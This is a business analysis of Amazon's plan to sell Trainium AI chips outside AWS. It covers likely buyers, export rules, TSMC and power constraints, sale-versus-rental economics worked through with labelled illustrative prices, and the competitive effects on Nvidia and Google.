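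Another bill, the Chip Security Act, could also affect buyers in friendly countries. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, so that officials could check whether anyone had diverted them. If the bill passed in December 2026, the deadline would arrive just as Amazon was preparing its first deliveries.

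The checks could involve inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A ministry that bought its own machines to escape foreign oversight is unlikely to welcome American inspectors or a chip that transmits its location. But the requirement would also apply to Nvidia's chips, so the law would make owning American hardware less attractive without disadvantaging Trainium in particular.

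### AI laboratories with their own data centres

AI laboratories would find it technically easiest to own Trainium chips, because Anthropic and OpenAI already have large contracts to rent them and Anthropic writes its own kernels. Google's plan to supply TPUs to outside data centres is a precedent, since ServerNews reports that a good share of those TPUs will go to Anthropic.

An AI lab that builds its own data centre can choose the site, network and cooling to suit its models. It also keeps its chips busy nearly all the time, so it gains little from being able to stop renting at short notice.

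Financing is the main argument against buying. At an invented price of $45,000 per chip, 100,000 chips would cost $4.5 billion, excluding the building. If the laboratory borrowed the whole sum for five years at 12% interest, and Amazon could borrow at 5%, the laboratory's repayments would be about $210 million a year higher than Amazon's on the same loan, or 24 cents for every hour each chip runs. The higher repayments would offset part of what the laboratory saved by not paying AWS's margin, and the laboratory would still owe the money if a better chip arrived in the second year.

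Labs that mainly do research would also run into the gaps in Trainium's software most often. If such a lab bought Trainium, it would more likely use the chips to serve finished models and keep Nvidia's for experiments.

### Specialist AI cloud companies

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave buy accelerators in bulk and rent them out, mostly to AI developers. They already have buildings, power and staff who can run dense racks, and Trainium could give them something cheaper to offer than Nvidia's GPUs.

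But neoclouds would compete with their own supplier. If a neocloud paid $45,000 per chip, Trainium3 would cost it about $1.56 an hour, compared with SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.05 for Amazon. AWS could rent out the same chip for a third less than the neocloud's price and make the same percentage profit. A neocloud would need some other advantage, such as spare electricity or a data centre in a country where customers don't want to use AWS. Local cloud companies in such countries may be the most plausible buyers in this group, and some would serve the same governments that want local control.

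Neoclouds also have close ties to Nvidia. The Information's *How Amazon Plays the Long, Expensive Data Center Game That Neoclouds Can’t* describes them as companies that Nvidia has "propped up". A neocloud that depends on Nvidia's support may be reluctant to give a rival's chips much space.

Resale value could determine which chip a buyer chooses. Suppose a neocloud plans to replace its chips after three years. If it buys a comparable Nvidia GPU for $53,000 and later sells it for 30% of that price (an invented figure), the GPU's net cost is $37,100. A Trainium chip bought for $45,000 with no resale value would cost 21% more, despite its lower purchase price.

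A resale market for Trainium might develop in time, but second owners would need software updates and spare parts from Amazon, which hasn't said whether it would provide them. Selling used chips abroad can also require an export licence, though that applies to Nvidia's GPUs as well.

### Large firms with steady work or data they won't move

A bank may keep its customers' records in its own buildings, and a hospital group may have decades of medical scans that would be slow and costly to copy to the cloud. Such organizations may find it simpler to bring the chips to the data. Firms with steady demand might also save money by buying the chips, because they would pay for each machine once and use it day and night.

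How much buyers save depends on how busy they keep the chips. Suppose AWS charged $3.00 an hour for a Trainium3 chip, an invented price, while owning one costs $1.56 an hour whether or not anyone uses it. A buyer would save money if it used the chip more than 52% of the time. A telecoms company whose chips were busy 80% of the time would pay $1.95 for each hour of use. A law firm that used its chips only 50 hours a week would pay $5.24, so renting would be cheaper. An owner would also avoid AWS's charges for storage, security and monitoring, but would have to provide those itself.

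The shortage of skilled people is the biggest obstacle for this group. If a firm with a single 144-chip system hired three specialists for a total of $750,000 a year, they would add about 59 cents to the cost of each chip-hour. The firm would have to keep its chips busy 72% of the time for buying to cost less than renting. For a firm with 10,000 chips and 20 such specialists, the extra cost would be only about six cents per chip-hour. Specialists would also be hard to find, because far more engineers know Nvidia's software than Amazon's.

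A firm that only needs to keep its data on site may therefore prefer to let AWS run the chips in its building. It could also buy Nvidia servers from a company such as Dell or HPE, which may already maintain its other equipment. Trainium would suit a firm that keeps several thousand chips busy with a few models that rarely change, but few firms outside the technology industry need that much computing.

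## Can Amazon make enough chips when the current ones are sold out?

Amazon can probably make enough chips to start selling them outside AWS on a small scale in late 2027. A large external business would need much more production from TSMC, which also makes chips for Nvidia.

The plan looks odd because companies don't normally seek new customers when they have little left to sell. Amazon's DeSantis called Trainium3 "largely sold out" in June 2026, and customers had reserved much of Trainium4 even before that.

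### What Amazon has already promised

Anthropic and OpenAI have the largest Trainium contracts that Amazon has described. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) said that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips, and that OpenAI would use about two gigawatts "through AWS infrastructure", starting in 2027. The sentence about Anthropic mentions only the chips, so Anthropic may be able to house some of them itself.

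In April, Jassy said Trainium had more than $225 billion in revenue commitments. Amazon has not updated that figure since, but it has regularly updated AWS's total backlog. The figures below come from MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* and the three results calls since then.

| End of quarter | AWS backlog |
| --- | --- |
| September 2025 | $200 billion |
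| December 2025 | $244 billion |
| March 2026 | $364 billion |
| June 2026 | $496 billion |
| September 2026 | $578 billion |

The March figure excludes a deal with Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, which Amazon announced after the quarter ended. It isn't clear whether the $225 billion for Trainium includes that deal. If it does, Trainium made up a little under half of everything AWS customers had contracted for as of April. If it doesn't, Trainium's share was about 62%, not counting the Anthropic deal.

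### How many chips are in a gigawatt?

A gigawatt is a billion watts, and cloud companies use it to describe how much electricity a group of data centres can draw. Estimating how many chips a gigawatt supports requires the power draw of each chip, which Amazon has not published. If a Trainium chip uses one kilowatt, including its share of the switches, processors and fans, and cooling and electrical losses in the building add 15%, each chip needs 1.15 kilowatts and a gigawatt supports about 870,000 chips.

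| Assumed power per chip | Chips per gigawatt | Anthropic (5 GW) | OpenAI (2 GW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 kW | 1.24 million | 6.2 million | 2.5 million |
| 1.0 kW | 0.87 million | 4.3 million | 1.7 million |
| 1.5 kW | 0.58 million | 2.9 million | 1.2 million |

At one kilowatt per chip, the two contracts add up to about 6.1 million chips, but the dollar commitments suggest that Amazon has firm orders for fewer. Jassy said in July that most of AWS's AI contracts run for at least five years. If the whole $225 billion paid for 6.1 million chips over five years, AWS would collect about $0.84 per chip-hour, less than the $1.05 that SemiAnalysis estimates a Trainium3 costs to own. Either the chips use more than one kilowatt each or the commitments cover only part of the seven gigawatts, and both could be true. Anthropic's "up to" wording points to the second explanation.

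Project Rainier is the cluster of Trainium2 chips that Amazon built for Anthropic, with its best-known site in Indiana. In October 2025, Amazon said that Rainier was running with nearly 500,000 chips, and that it expected Anthropic to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips, in Rainier and elsewhere, by the end of that year. Even at one kilowatt each, which may be too high for Trainium2, 500,000 chips would need less than 0.6 gigawatts. By that estimate, Anthropic's new ceiling equals almost nine Rainiers.

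### How fast is Amazon adding chips?

Jassy told investors in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million chips a year, including Nvidia's GPUs. In April, Amazon had said that more than half of the AI chips it received over the previous 12 months were Trainium. If that share has held, Amazon is installing at least 1.1 million Trainium chips a year.

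At that rate, 6.1 million chips would take five and a half years. Amazon will have to increase production just to satisfy Anthropic and OpenAI, even before it supplies anyone else. Newer generations will help because each chip does more work, but they may also use more power, and the contracts are measured in gigawatts.

A first round of external sales would barely affect Amazon's chip supply. A hundred of the largest Trainium3 UltraServers contain 14,400 chips, which is less than five days of Trainium installations at the current rate. Amazon could set that many aside and still truthfully tell its cloud customers that it was sold out. But ten thousand of these systems would take more than a year of installations.

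### Which step is the tightest?

The slowest step in the supply chain limits how many working chips Amazon gets. Extra memory is useless without silicon to attach it to, and a finished rack can't run without electricity.

DeSantis told Bloomberg that the main challenge would be getting enough supply from TSMC, whose manufacturing capacity TechSpot describes as limited. Amazon can't easily switch manufacturers, because engineers design a chip for one manufacturer's process, and moving it to another means redoing much of the physical layout and testing it again. TSMC can't expand quickly either, because a new factory takes years to build and equip.

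Amazon needs surprisingly few wafers. The Trainium2 wafer that Rami Sinno showed Time's reporter held about 100 chips. If a Trainium3 wafer also yields 100 good pieces of silicon, and each finished chip needs two, then 1.1 million chips would take about 22,000 wafers a year. The hundred external systems would take fewer than 300. But the wafers have to come from TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, where Amazon competes with other large chip designers. DeSantis didn't say what share of that capacity Amazon has.

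His remark could also refer to packaging, which joins each chip's silicon to its HBM with wiring too fine for an ordinary circuit board. TSMC does much of this work for the AI industry on separate production lines, so Amazon could have plenty of wafers and still wait for finished chips. Packaging mistakes are expensive because they can ruin the memory as well as the silicon.

High memory prices have been a bigger problem for Amazon than shortages. On the April call, according to MarketBeat's transcript, Jassy said that memory costs had "skyrocketed" and that the industry couldn't make enough. But he said Amazon had seen the shortage coming in the second half of 2025 and secured a significant amount from its suppliers, so it was "not capacity constrained there". By July, the higher prices had raised Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 from about $200 billion to $220 billion.

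Trainium4 could make memory scarcer. Amazon aims to give each chip twice as much HBM as Trainium3 has, so the same number of chips would need twice as much memory. If HBM cost $15 a gigabyte (an invented price), each Trainium3 would contain about $2,200 of it and each Trainium4 about $4,300. A 50% price rise would then add around $2,200 to the cost of a Trainium4. Amazon can't pass that increase on to customers with signed contracts, because their prices are fixed for the length of the contract, as Jassy said in July. It could charge outside buyers in late 2027 based on what memory costs by then, but it could do the same with new cloud customers.

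The supply of boards, racks and cooling equipment looks easiest to expand. Several Taiwanese companies already make these parts for Trainium3, and adding an assembly line is much simpler than building a chip factory. A missing connector or pump can still delay a rack, but Amazon has more suppliers to choose from.

The last requirement is data centers to house the chips. AWS added about 3.8 gigawatts of power in the year to October 2025, and CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* reported that AWS expected to add at least one more gigawatt in the following quarter. AWS aims to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027, and Jassy said this July that it was on schedule.

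At 1.15 kilowatts each, 1.1 million Trainium chips a year need roughly 1.3 gigawatts of power. Garman also plans to add two million more Nvidia GPUs over two years, or a million a year. If each GPU needs 2.3 kilowatts, including the building's overhead, they take another 2.3 gigawatts a year. The total of 3.6 gigawatts is nearly all the power AWS added in the year to October 2025, and AWS also needs power for its ordinary servers. AWS is adding power faster now, but this rough estimate suggests that chips and buildings are in similarly short supply.

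On present evidence, TSMC is the biggest constraint, followed closely by the availability of powered buildings. DeSantis, who is in the best position to know, named TSMC.

### Why sell to outsiders anyway?

#### Other companies have buildings

Suppose, using invented numbers, that TSMC can supply Amazon with 100,000 Trainium chips a month but AWS has power for only 90,000. Amazon could sell the other 10,000 without taking any from its cloud customers. If AWS instead had power for 120,000, every chip Amazon sold outside its cloud would be one AWS could have used in its own data centres.

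AWS was probably closer to the second case in late 2026, if DeSantis is right about TSMC. Late 2027 could be different because data centres take so long to build. Jassy said in July, according to StatementDog's transcript, that Amazon starts spending on a data centre about two years before it can install servers, but typically buys the servers only a few months before they go into use. Spending on a data centre that opens in late 2027 therefore began in late 2025, when AWS's backlog was well under half its present size.

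On the July call, Wells Fargo analyst Ken Gawrelski asked what the growing backlog meant for capacity in 2028 and beyond. The backlog was by then two and a half times its size when Amazon set its target of doubling power by the end of 2027. Jassy replied that Amazon's spending projections already took the backlog into account, but he didn't give a new target for power. By October the backlog was almost three times its size when Amazon set the target.

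In that case, AWS could easily run short of buildings if TSMC delivers the chips. A buyer with an empty data hall that already has power would have what Amazon lacked. This is the best explanation of why a sold-out company would sell hardware, but it depends on chip production growing faster than AWS's power supply, and Amazon has not said it expects this.

#### Bigger orders get better treatment

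Suppliers tend to supply their largest customers first when parts are scarce. Jassy said in April that memory makers were doing this, and that it was pushing companies with their own data centres towards the cloud, where supply was better. An outside buyer of a complete Trainium rack would benefit similarly, since it would include memory Amazon had already secured.

Outside orders would also make Amazon a bigger customer of TSMC and the memory companies, but not by much at first. The hundred systems in the earlier example would add just over 1% to Amazon's yearly Trainium volume, which is unlikely to get it lower prices or higher priority. Amazon would need outside orders for hundreds of thousands of chips a year before its suppliers noticed much difference, so better supply terms are more plausible as a long-term aim than as a reason to start selling in 2027.

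#### The timing suits a change of generation

AWS's two-year expansion ends in late 2027, but the new data centres need chips to fill them, so they don't free any up. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon earnings preview*, just before the October results, that AWS's capacity was booked for 2026 and most of 2027.

The arrival of Trainium4 explains the date better. As large customers move to the new chip, fewer will want additional Trainium3 systems, and Amazon could sell those elsewhere. How many it could offer depends partly on manufacturing. If TSMC makes both generations on the same lines, each wafer used for Trainium3 is one that Amazon can't use for Trainium4. If Trainium4 moves to a newer process, Amazon could keep ordering Trainium3 for outside buyers. A delay to Trainium4 would leave fewer Trainium3 chips for those buyers, because AWS's customers would keep taking them.

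Amazon could also sell to companies that have already reserved chips, as Jassy hinted in April. If a cloud customer bought 10,000 chips for its own data centre instead of renting them from AWS, Amazon would make an external sale without producing any extra chips.

### Does Amazon have chips it can't use?

A sceptic would say that a company with more demand than it can meet has no need to sell its chips elsewhere, so Amazon must be short of customers or places to put the chips. Every claim that Trainium is sold out comes from Amazon. The terms "largely" and "nearly fully" also don't specify how many chips remain unsold, and a reservation for 2027 doesn't mean the chips are in use.

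The demand is concentrated too. In July, Jassy described AI demand as a barbell, with AI labs using enormous amounts of computing at one end and companies saving money on jobs such as customer service at the other. In the middle is the software that companies run every day, most of which does not yet use AI heavily. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, and the rising value of that investment added $16.8 billion to its pre-tax profit in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's use of Trainium is therefore weaker evidence of demand than use by a company Amazon has not helped to finance. If Anthropic grew more slowly than it expects, Amazon might suddenly need to find other customers for a lot of chips.

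But the evidence from 2026 suggests that customers want Amazon's chips. According to 鲍, Jassy said in October that customers were buying capacity almost as soon as Amazon installed it. That is another of Amazon's own claims, but AWS's sales support it. They grew 39% in the third quarter, and although that figure covers the whole cloud business, it counts revenue already earned.

There is also little sign that chips are piling up in warehouses. Amazon said in April that it had "landed" more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months, and its October installation rate works out at 2.25 million a year. The two figures cover different periods, and deliveries have probably risen since April, so comparing them doesn't rule out a backlog of uninstalled chips. But a large backlog would be strange, because Amazon says it buys its servers only a few months before it needs them.

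The sceptic's argument about space is stronger than the one about demand. AWS's customers also want Nvidia's GPUs, and by the rough estimate above, the GPUs AWS plans to add need more power than its new Trainium chips. If AWS has to give much of its new space in 2027 to Nvidia's chips, it could run out of room for Trainium while customers still want more of it.

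## How do external sales fit Amazon's chip strategy and finances?

Amazon designed its chips to lower its own costs, and in 2027 those savings will still matter much more to its finances than external sales. Selling a chip brings in cash sooner than renting it out. Whether the sale is also more profitable depends mostly on whether AWS could have rented out the same chip.

### Spending less on other companies' chips

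The price AWS pays for an Nvidia accelerator includes Nvidia's profit. If Annapurna designs the chip instead, Amazon can keep that profit or share it with customers through lower prices. In his April letter, Jassy wrote that at scale he expected Trainium to "save us tens of billions of capex dollars per year". (Capex, or capital expenditure, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers.) He also expected AWS's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, to be several percentage points higher than if it relied on other companies' chips for inference.

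Amazon could plausibly save tens of billions of dollars a year by using its own chips instead of Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 chip costs Amazon about $30,000 less than a comparable Nvidia GPU. If Amazon installs 1.1 million Trainium chips a year and each replaces one GPU, it saves about $33 billion. The savings are smaller if some of those chips are Trainium2s, which do less work, and Amazon also has to pay for chip design.

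Customers get part of the benefit of Amazon's custom chips. 鲍 reports that those using Graviton and Trainium saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AWS's share is harder to determine. Its operating income that quarter was $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, a margin of 39%. Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's chief financial officer, said in July that cheaper custom chips had helped AWS's efficiency, but he also credited better software and fuller use of its servers.

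Amazon can save this money without selling any chips. Graviton has been cutting AWS's costs since 2018, and 98% of the 1,000 largest EC2 customers use it through AWS.

### A chip business with its own accounts

Xie and colleagues say the December 2025 reorganisation gave Annapurna its own profit and loss account. An external sale would now count as revenue for DeSantis's organisation, not AWS. If the two disagree over who gets the chips, Jassy can decide.

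Separate accounts also require a price for the chips Annapurna supplies to AWS. If AWS pays only what a chip costs to make, all the profit from renting it out appears in AWS's results, but much of that profit moves to Annapurna if AWS pays what Nvidia would charge for a similar chip. Amazon's total profit is the same either way. Amazon still reports results for only three divisions (North America, International and AWS), so investors can't see how well Annapurna is doing.

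Bezos said chips could become Amazon's fourth "pillar", an idea Jassy had already raised in his April letter, where he described them as an opportunity to build "what could be a new pillar for Amazon".

Size alone doesn't seem to make a business one of Amazon's pillars. Advertising brought in more than $70 billion in the year to March 2026, according to Amazon's first-quarter results, but it isn't among the pillars that TechSpot lists. The chips business is smaller and earns its money through AWS, which is already on the list. External sales would give the chips business revenue of its own.

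### What the run rate counts

Amazon has published three run rates for its chips in 2026, but they don't all cover the same products.

| Date in 2026 | Run rate | Chips included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Over $10 billion | Trainium and Graviton |
| April | Over $20 billion | Trainium, Graviton and Nitro |
| July | Over $25 billion | The whole chips business |

The February figure comes from Amazon's results for the last quarter of 2025. The run rate seems to have doubled by April, but Amazon had added Nitro to the total by then and hasn't said how much of the increase came from Nitro.

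The figures for April and July are easier to compare. An increase from $20 billion to $25 billion is 25% in one quarter, or about 144% over a year at the same rate. Both figures are minimums, so the calculation is rough, but it fits the triple-digit annual growth that Chen (2026) reported in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*.

StatementDog's Chinese summary of the July call gives Trainium and Graviton more than $25 billion each, but the English transcript shows that Jassy gave one figure for the whole chip business. He also said that AWS's AI revenue had a run rate of more than $25 billion. The two totals overlap, since Trainium rentals presumably count towards both. The AI total would also include rentals of Nvidia's GPUs, while the chip total would include non-AI uses of Graviton, such as running a website.

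### Where the $50 billion comes from

In April, Jassy estimated that a standalone business selling that year's chips to AWS and others would bring in $50 billion, two and a half times the actual run rate. Most of the gap comes from timing, because a seller records a chip's full price as revenue at once.

The gap is widest when production is growing fast. A hypothetical company can either sell a chip for $45,000 or rent it out for $12,000 a year over five years. Its production doubles every year and reaches 1,000 chips this year. This year's chips enter service gradually, so on average they earn half a year's rent.

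| | Revenue if it rents out every chip | Revenue if it sells this year's chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production has doubled every year | About $17 million | $45 million |
| Production has been 1,000 every year | $60 million | $45 million |

Selling looks far better than renting when production doubles every year, because most of the chips are new and have earned little rent. If production is steady, the company collects rent on five years' worth of chips, and renting brings in more. Jassy's $50 billion figure therefore reflects how fast Amazon's chip production has grown, but it doesn't show that selling would earn Amazon more in the long run.

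AWS would also be by far the largest customer of Jassy's hypothetical company. Amazon's published accounts would exclude Annapurna's sales to AWS because both are part of Amazon. If outside buyers accounted for 5% of the $50 billion, Amazon would report $2.5 billion in external chip sales.

Jassy didn't say what price he assumed. At $45,000 each, 1.1 million Trainium chips would come to about $50 billion, leaving nothing for Graviton or Nitro. He must have assumed either a lower price for Trainium or more chips.

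### Could it reach $100 billion?

TechSpot wrote that the chips business's revenue could reach $100 billion by the time the first chips ship, based on the $50 billion figure and growth of more than 100% a year. The Russian report *Amazon вступит в конкуренцию с Nvidia и AMD на рынке ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026) gives the same forecast.

Going from $50 billion to $100 billion by the end of 2027, about 20 months after Jassy's letter, would take growth of about 50% a year. Doubling every 12 months would bring the figure to almost $160 billion, so $100 billion is, if anything, cautious.

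However, the growth rate describes what Amazon earns from all the chips in service, while the $50 billion is the value of one year's production. If the company in the example made 1,000 chips again next year, its sales value would stay at $45 million, but its rental revenue would rise by about two-thirds because more chips would be in service for the full year. Amazon's run rate could likewise keep growing fast for a while after production levelled off.

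Amazon would have to make twice as many chips to reach $100 billion at the same prices, and its ability to do so depends largely on TSMC. Higher chip prices would also raise the total, and Trainium4 may well cost more than Trainium3 because it has twice the memory.

Even if Amazon reached $100 billion, most of that would be the value of chips it supplied to itself. Открытые системы obscures this by presenting the $50 billion as what direct sales could bring in. Applying the same growth to the actual run rate gives a more useful forecast. If the mid-2026 run rate of $25 billion kept doubling every year, it would reach about $70 billion by the end of 2027, nearly all from AWS's customers.

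### One chip, rented or sold

A single Trainium3 chip shows how a sale and a rental differ for Amazon. The comparison uses these assumptions:

- The chip costs Amazon $22,500, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's estimate.
- It runs day and night for five years, and the building, power and other running costs come to $0.54 an hour.
- AWS rents it out for $1.34 an hour, the published on-demand price of a first-generation Trainium chip, used here in place of a Trainium3 price.
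- The sale price is $45,000, an invented figure that is twice the chip's cost.

| | Rental through AWS | External sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash from the customer | $58,700 over five years | $45,000 on delivery |
| Cost of the chip | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| Building, power and other running costs | AWS pays $23,700 | The buyer pays |
| Amazon's profit before tax | $12,500 | $22,500 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 21% | 50% |
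| Amazon's net cash after one year | Minus $15,500 | Plus $22,500 |
| Possible later revenue | Storage, databases and other AWS services | Support, spare parts and upgrades |

Trainium3 should rent for more than a first-generation chip, but large customers don't pay the posted price. Jassy said in July that servers and networking equipment take a little under three years on average to pay for themselves. At $1.34 an hour, the chip in the example takes 3.2 years, so that price is probably only a little too low.

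In the table, Amazon earns more by selling a chip for $45,000 than by renting it out, but the buyer would save money by renting. Owning the chip costs about $1.56 an hour, while renting it costs $1.34. Owning becomes cheaper only if the price falls below about $35,000, and at that price Amazon's profit is $12,500, the same as from the rental. When both sides have the same running costs, any discount that makes owning cheaper than renting leaves Amazon with less profit than the rental would.

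A higher rental price makes a sale more attractive to the buyer and less attractive to Amazon. If AWS rented out the chip for about $1.72 an hour, it would earn a 39% margin, matching its overall margin in the third quarter, and make about $29,000 in profit over five years. Selling the chip for $45,000 instead would earn Amazon more than $6,000 less.

Amazon can still earn more from a sale in some cases. A ministry might pay extra to control its own machines, and a company with cheap electricity and an empty building has lower running costs than AWS. Selling also protects Amazon if demand falls, because the buyer bears that risk. If customers used the rented chip only 80% of the time and its running costs stayed the same, AWS's five-year profit would fall from $12,500 to about $800.

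Renting out chips brings Amazon more later revenue than selling them. Jassy says AI customers also buy more of AWS's other services, partly because agents run many of their tools on ordinary processors. If a customer spent an extra 20 cents (an illustrative figure) on those services for every dollar of Trainium rental, and AWS earned its usual margin, the rental would bring in about $4,500 more profit. Amazon could charge customers who bought chips for support, but it would also have to pay for repairs under any warranty.

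Borrowing costs also favour renting over selling. After running costs, the rented chip brings in about $7,000 a year. If Amazon borrows at 5%, five years of those payments are worth about $30,300 to Amazon today. A buyer who borrows at 12% would pay no more than about $25,300 upfront to avoid the same payments. At that price, Amazon would make only $2,800 above the chip's cost.

In July, Jassy did not compare the return on external sales with the return on AWS's main business. In the example, the return on a sale is much higher. AWS earns $2,500 a year on the rented chip and has an average of about $11,250 tied up in it over its life, an annual return of 22%. If Amazon had $22,500 tied up in a chip for six months before selling it for $45,000, it would double its money in that time.

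But return on capital is the right measure only if Amazon is short of capital. If it is short of chips, total profit per chip matters more, and that may be higher when AWS rents chips out than when it sells them.

### Would sales take business from AWS?

A company that buys Trainium may no longer need to rent it from AWS. DeSantis responded to this worry by saying there is "so much underconsumption in AI", meaning customers would use far more AI computing if they could get it, so another would replace any customer that left.

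He is right about customers, as long as others are waiting for chips. If a customer renting 10,000 chips decides to buy its own instead, AWS rents the vacated chips to the next in line and loses nothing. Amazon also earns a profit on the sale.

However, if AWS had space and power for the 10,000 chips that Amazon sold, it could have rented them out instead. At $1.34 per chip an hour, AWS would give up about $117 million a year in revenue. Over five years, the lost rental profit would be $125 million, less than the $225 million Amazon would make by selling the chips for $45,000 each. At $1.72 an hour, the lost profit would be about $290 million, so Amazon would make more by renting the chips out than by selling them.

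DeSantis's reply therefore holds best when customers are waiting but AWS has nowhere to put more chips. It also holds when the buyer would never have used AWS, provided that Amazon can make enough chips for both. It fails in at least two situations:

- **AWS has buildings ready but not enough chips.** Amazon expects AWS's sales to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That would add roughly $70 billion in 2027 alone, and AWS will need a lot of chips to do it.
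- **The shortage ends.** A customer that buys its own chips then leaves AWS with idle ones. This could happen if supply catches up, or if better software lets each chip serve many more people.

Jassy's forecasts suggest that there will still be a shortage when sales begin, but the chips will last for at least five years. A cloud company that buys them in late 2027 could still be renting them out in 2032, when AWS may have capacity to spare. By then the buyer will have paid for the machines and can cut its prices to just above its running costs.

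AWS's long contracts give it some protection, because customers can't simply leave when Amazon starts selling chips. But when those contracts come up for renewal, a large customer could threaten to buy its own chips unless AWS lowers the rent. Amazon might lose revenue this way even if the customer never bought any chips.

Amazon could also lose cloud business other than chip rentals. Jassy says customers choose AWS for AI partly because they want to run models near their other software and data. He estimates that 85% of companies' computing spending is still on their own premises, and he expects most of it to move to the cloud over the next 10 to 20 years. A bank that can run its models on Trainium in its own building has one less reason to move its other software and data to AWS.

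Bedrock could lose the most business from external Trainium sales. Millward reports that Jassy thinks the service could become as large as EC2. A company with its own Trainium racks could run an open-weight model without paying for Bedrock. But Bedrock also offers models companies can't download, such as Claude, so some rack owners would also use Bedrock.

### What sales could do for Amazon's cash flow

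Amazon's capital spending is rising much faster than its profit. It expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. D'Innocenzio notes that the total also covers robots and satellites, but most of it is for AWS and AI.

Amazon had spent about $172 billion of the forecast total for the year by the end of September. It spent $43.2 billion in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat, $53.1 billion in the second and $75.9 billion in the third. To match the forecast, fourth-quarter spending would have to fall sharply, to about $48 billion, so the total for the year could well be higher.

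AWS earned $17.8 billion in operating income in the third quarter. At that rate, it would earn about $71 billion a year, a third of the planned capital spending. Amazon's retail and advertising businesses help pay for the rest. Amazon's operations as a whole brought in $168.3 billion in cash in the year to September, but the company spent about $211 billion on property and equipment. That left free cash flow at minus $42.4 billion, down from $1.2 billion in the year to March.

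AWS can report large profits while Amazon spends more cash than it takes in, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. A $22,500 chip that lasts five years reduces profit by $4,500 a year, although Amazon pays the full amount upfront. Jassy expects cash flow to recover once the new data centres have been earning money for a few years.

External sales would help with this because Amazon gets its money back on delivery, and sooner if it asks for deposits. The buyer also provides the data center. But Amazon won't save money on construction if it keeps building as fast as it can for its cloud customers, which seems likely while AWS has more orders than it can fill.

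External sales would add little to Amazon's finances at first. If Amazon sold 100,000 chips in a year at $45,000 each, it would take in $4.5 billion, equal to about 2% of AWS's current run rate. After paying for the chips, it would have $2.25 billion left, enough to cover about 5% of the cash shortfall.

To cover the whole $42.4 billion this way, Amazon would have to sell about 1.9 million chips, well over a year's worth of Trainium at the current rate. If it instead sold chips that AWS had planned to install, about 1.1 million would be enough, because in the example, moving a chip from rental to sale improves Amazon's cash position after one year by $38,000. But AWS now installs roughly that many Trainium chips in a year, and it would struggle to meet its growth forecast without them.

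Amazon doesn't need external sales to pay its bills. It issued debt in 2026, and Olsavsky said in July that it had many other ways to raise money. Jassy said in October that Amazon could afford its investment plan, but D'Innocenzio attributes the fall in its shares that evening partly to investors' worries about how much cash it was using. If borrowing became expensive or shareholders demanded lower spending, Amazon might sell chips for immediate cash even if it could earn more by renting them out for five years.

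## What would it change for Nvidia and Google?

In 2027 and 2028, external sales of Trainium would probably take little business from Nvidia, because Amazon could supply only a small fraction of the chips Nvidia does. Nvidia could lose more if large buyers used the new option to bargain for lower prices. Google would face more direct competition, because it already supplies its own AI chip, the TPU, to some of the few companies that can easily work without Nvidia.

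### How big is Nvidia's lead?

Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. At that rate it would take in about $430 billion a year, 17 times the $25 billion figure that Amazon gave in July for all its chips.

The comparison is a little unfair to Amazon, because Nvidia records a chip's full price when it sells it, while Amazon mostly rents its chips out. Jassy estimates that Amazon's chips would bring in $50 billion a year if it sold them, which would narrow the gap to about nine times.

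Sales figures also exaggerate Nvidia's share of the world's AI accelerators, because the chips that Amazon and Google make for themselves have no sale price. More than half of the AI chips Amazon received in the year to April were Trainium. Nvidia may still have supplied more of the computing power, because a GB300 GPU has almost twice the peak speed of a Trainium3, and many of the Trainium chips were older than that.

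The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, spent $60.1 billion with Nvidia in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses spent $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Given the growth of the total, the hyperscalers' spending must have risen by only about 70%.

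Several hyperscalers design their own accelerators, and Nvidia has competed with those chips for years. Most companies in the second group have no chip of their own, and until recently they could only rent Trainium chips or TPUs. External sales would let Amazon compete for the hardware budgets of Nvidia's fastest-growing group of customers.

### What a 75% gross margin allows

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the October quarter, so on average it charged about four times what its products cost to make. A rival with much higher costs can still undercut that price and make a profit. Xie and colleagues quote "your margin is my opportunity," Jeff Bezos's old line about this.

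The same margin gives Nvidia plenty of room to respond. Suppose Amazon sold Trainium3 for $45,000, an invented price. Based on SemiAnalysis's benchmark, buyers would then get 1.33 to 1.53 times as much output per dollar as they would from the GB300. SemiAnalysis's hourly cost for the GB300 implies that a large buyer pays roughly $70,000 per GPU. To match Trainium3, Nvidia would have to cut that to between $35,000 and $45,000. If each GPU costs Nvidia a quarter of the $70,000 to make, its gross margin on those sales would fall to between 50% and 61%. Its actual margin would be lower, because part of the $70,000 goes to the companies that build the servers, and they might not share the cut.

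Nvidia could therefore afford to match Amazon's price, but it would have little reason to while Amazon sells so few chips. A 10% price cut for every data-centre customer would reduce Nvidia's annual profit by about $43 billion. If Amazon sold 100,000 Trainium chips in a year and each replaced a GB300, Nvidia would lose only about $5 billion. Nvidia would do better to let those sales go, or to offer a private discount to the few customers who might leave.

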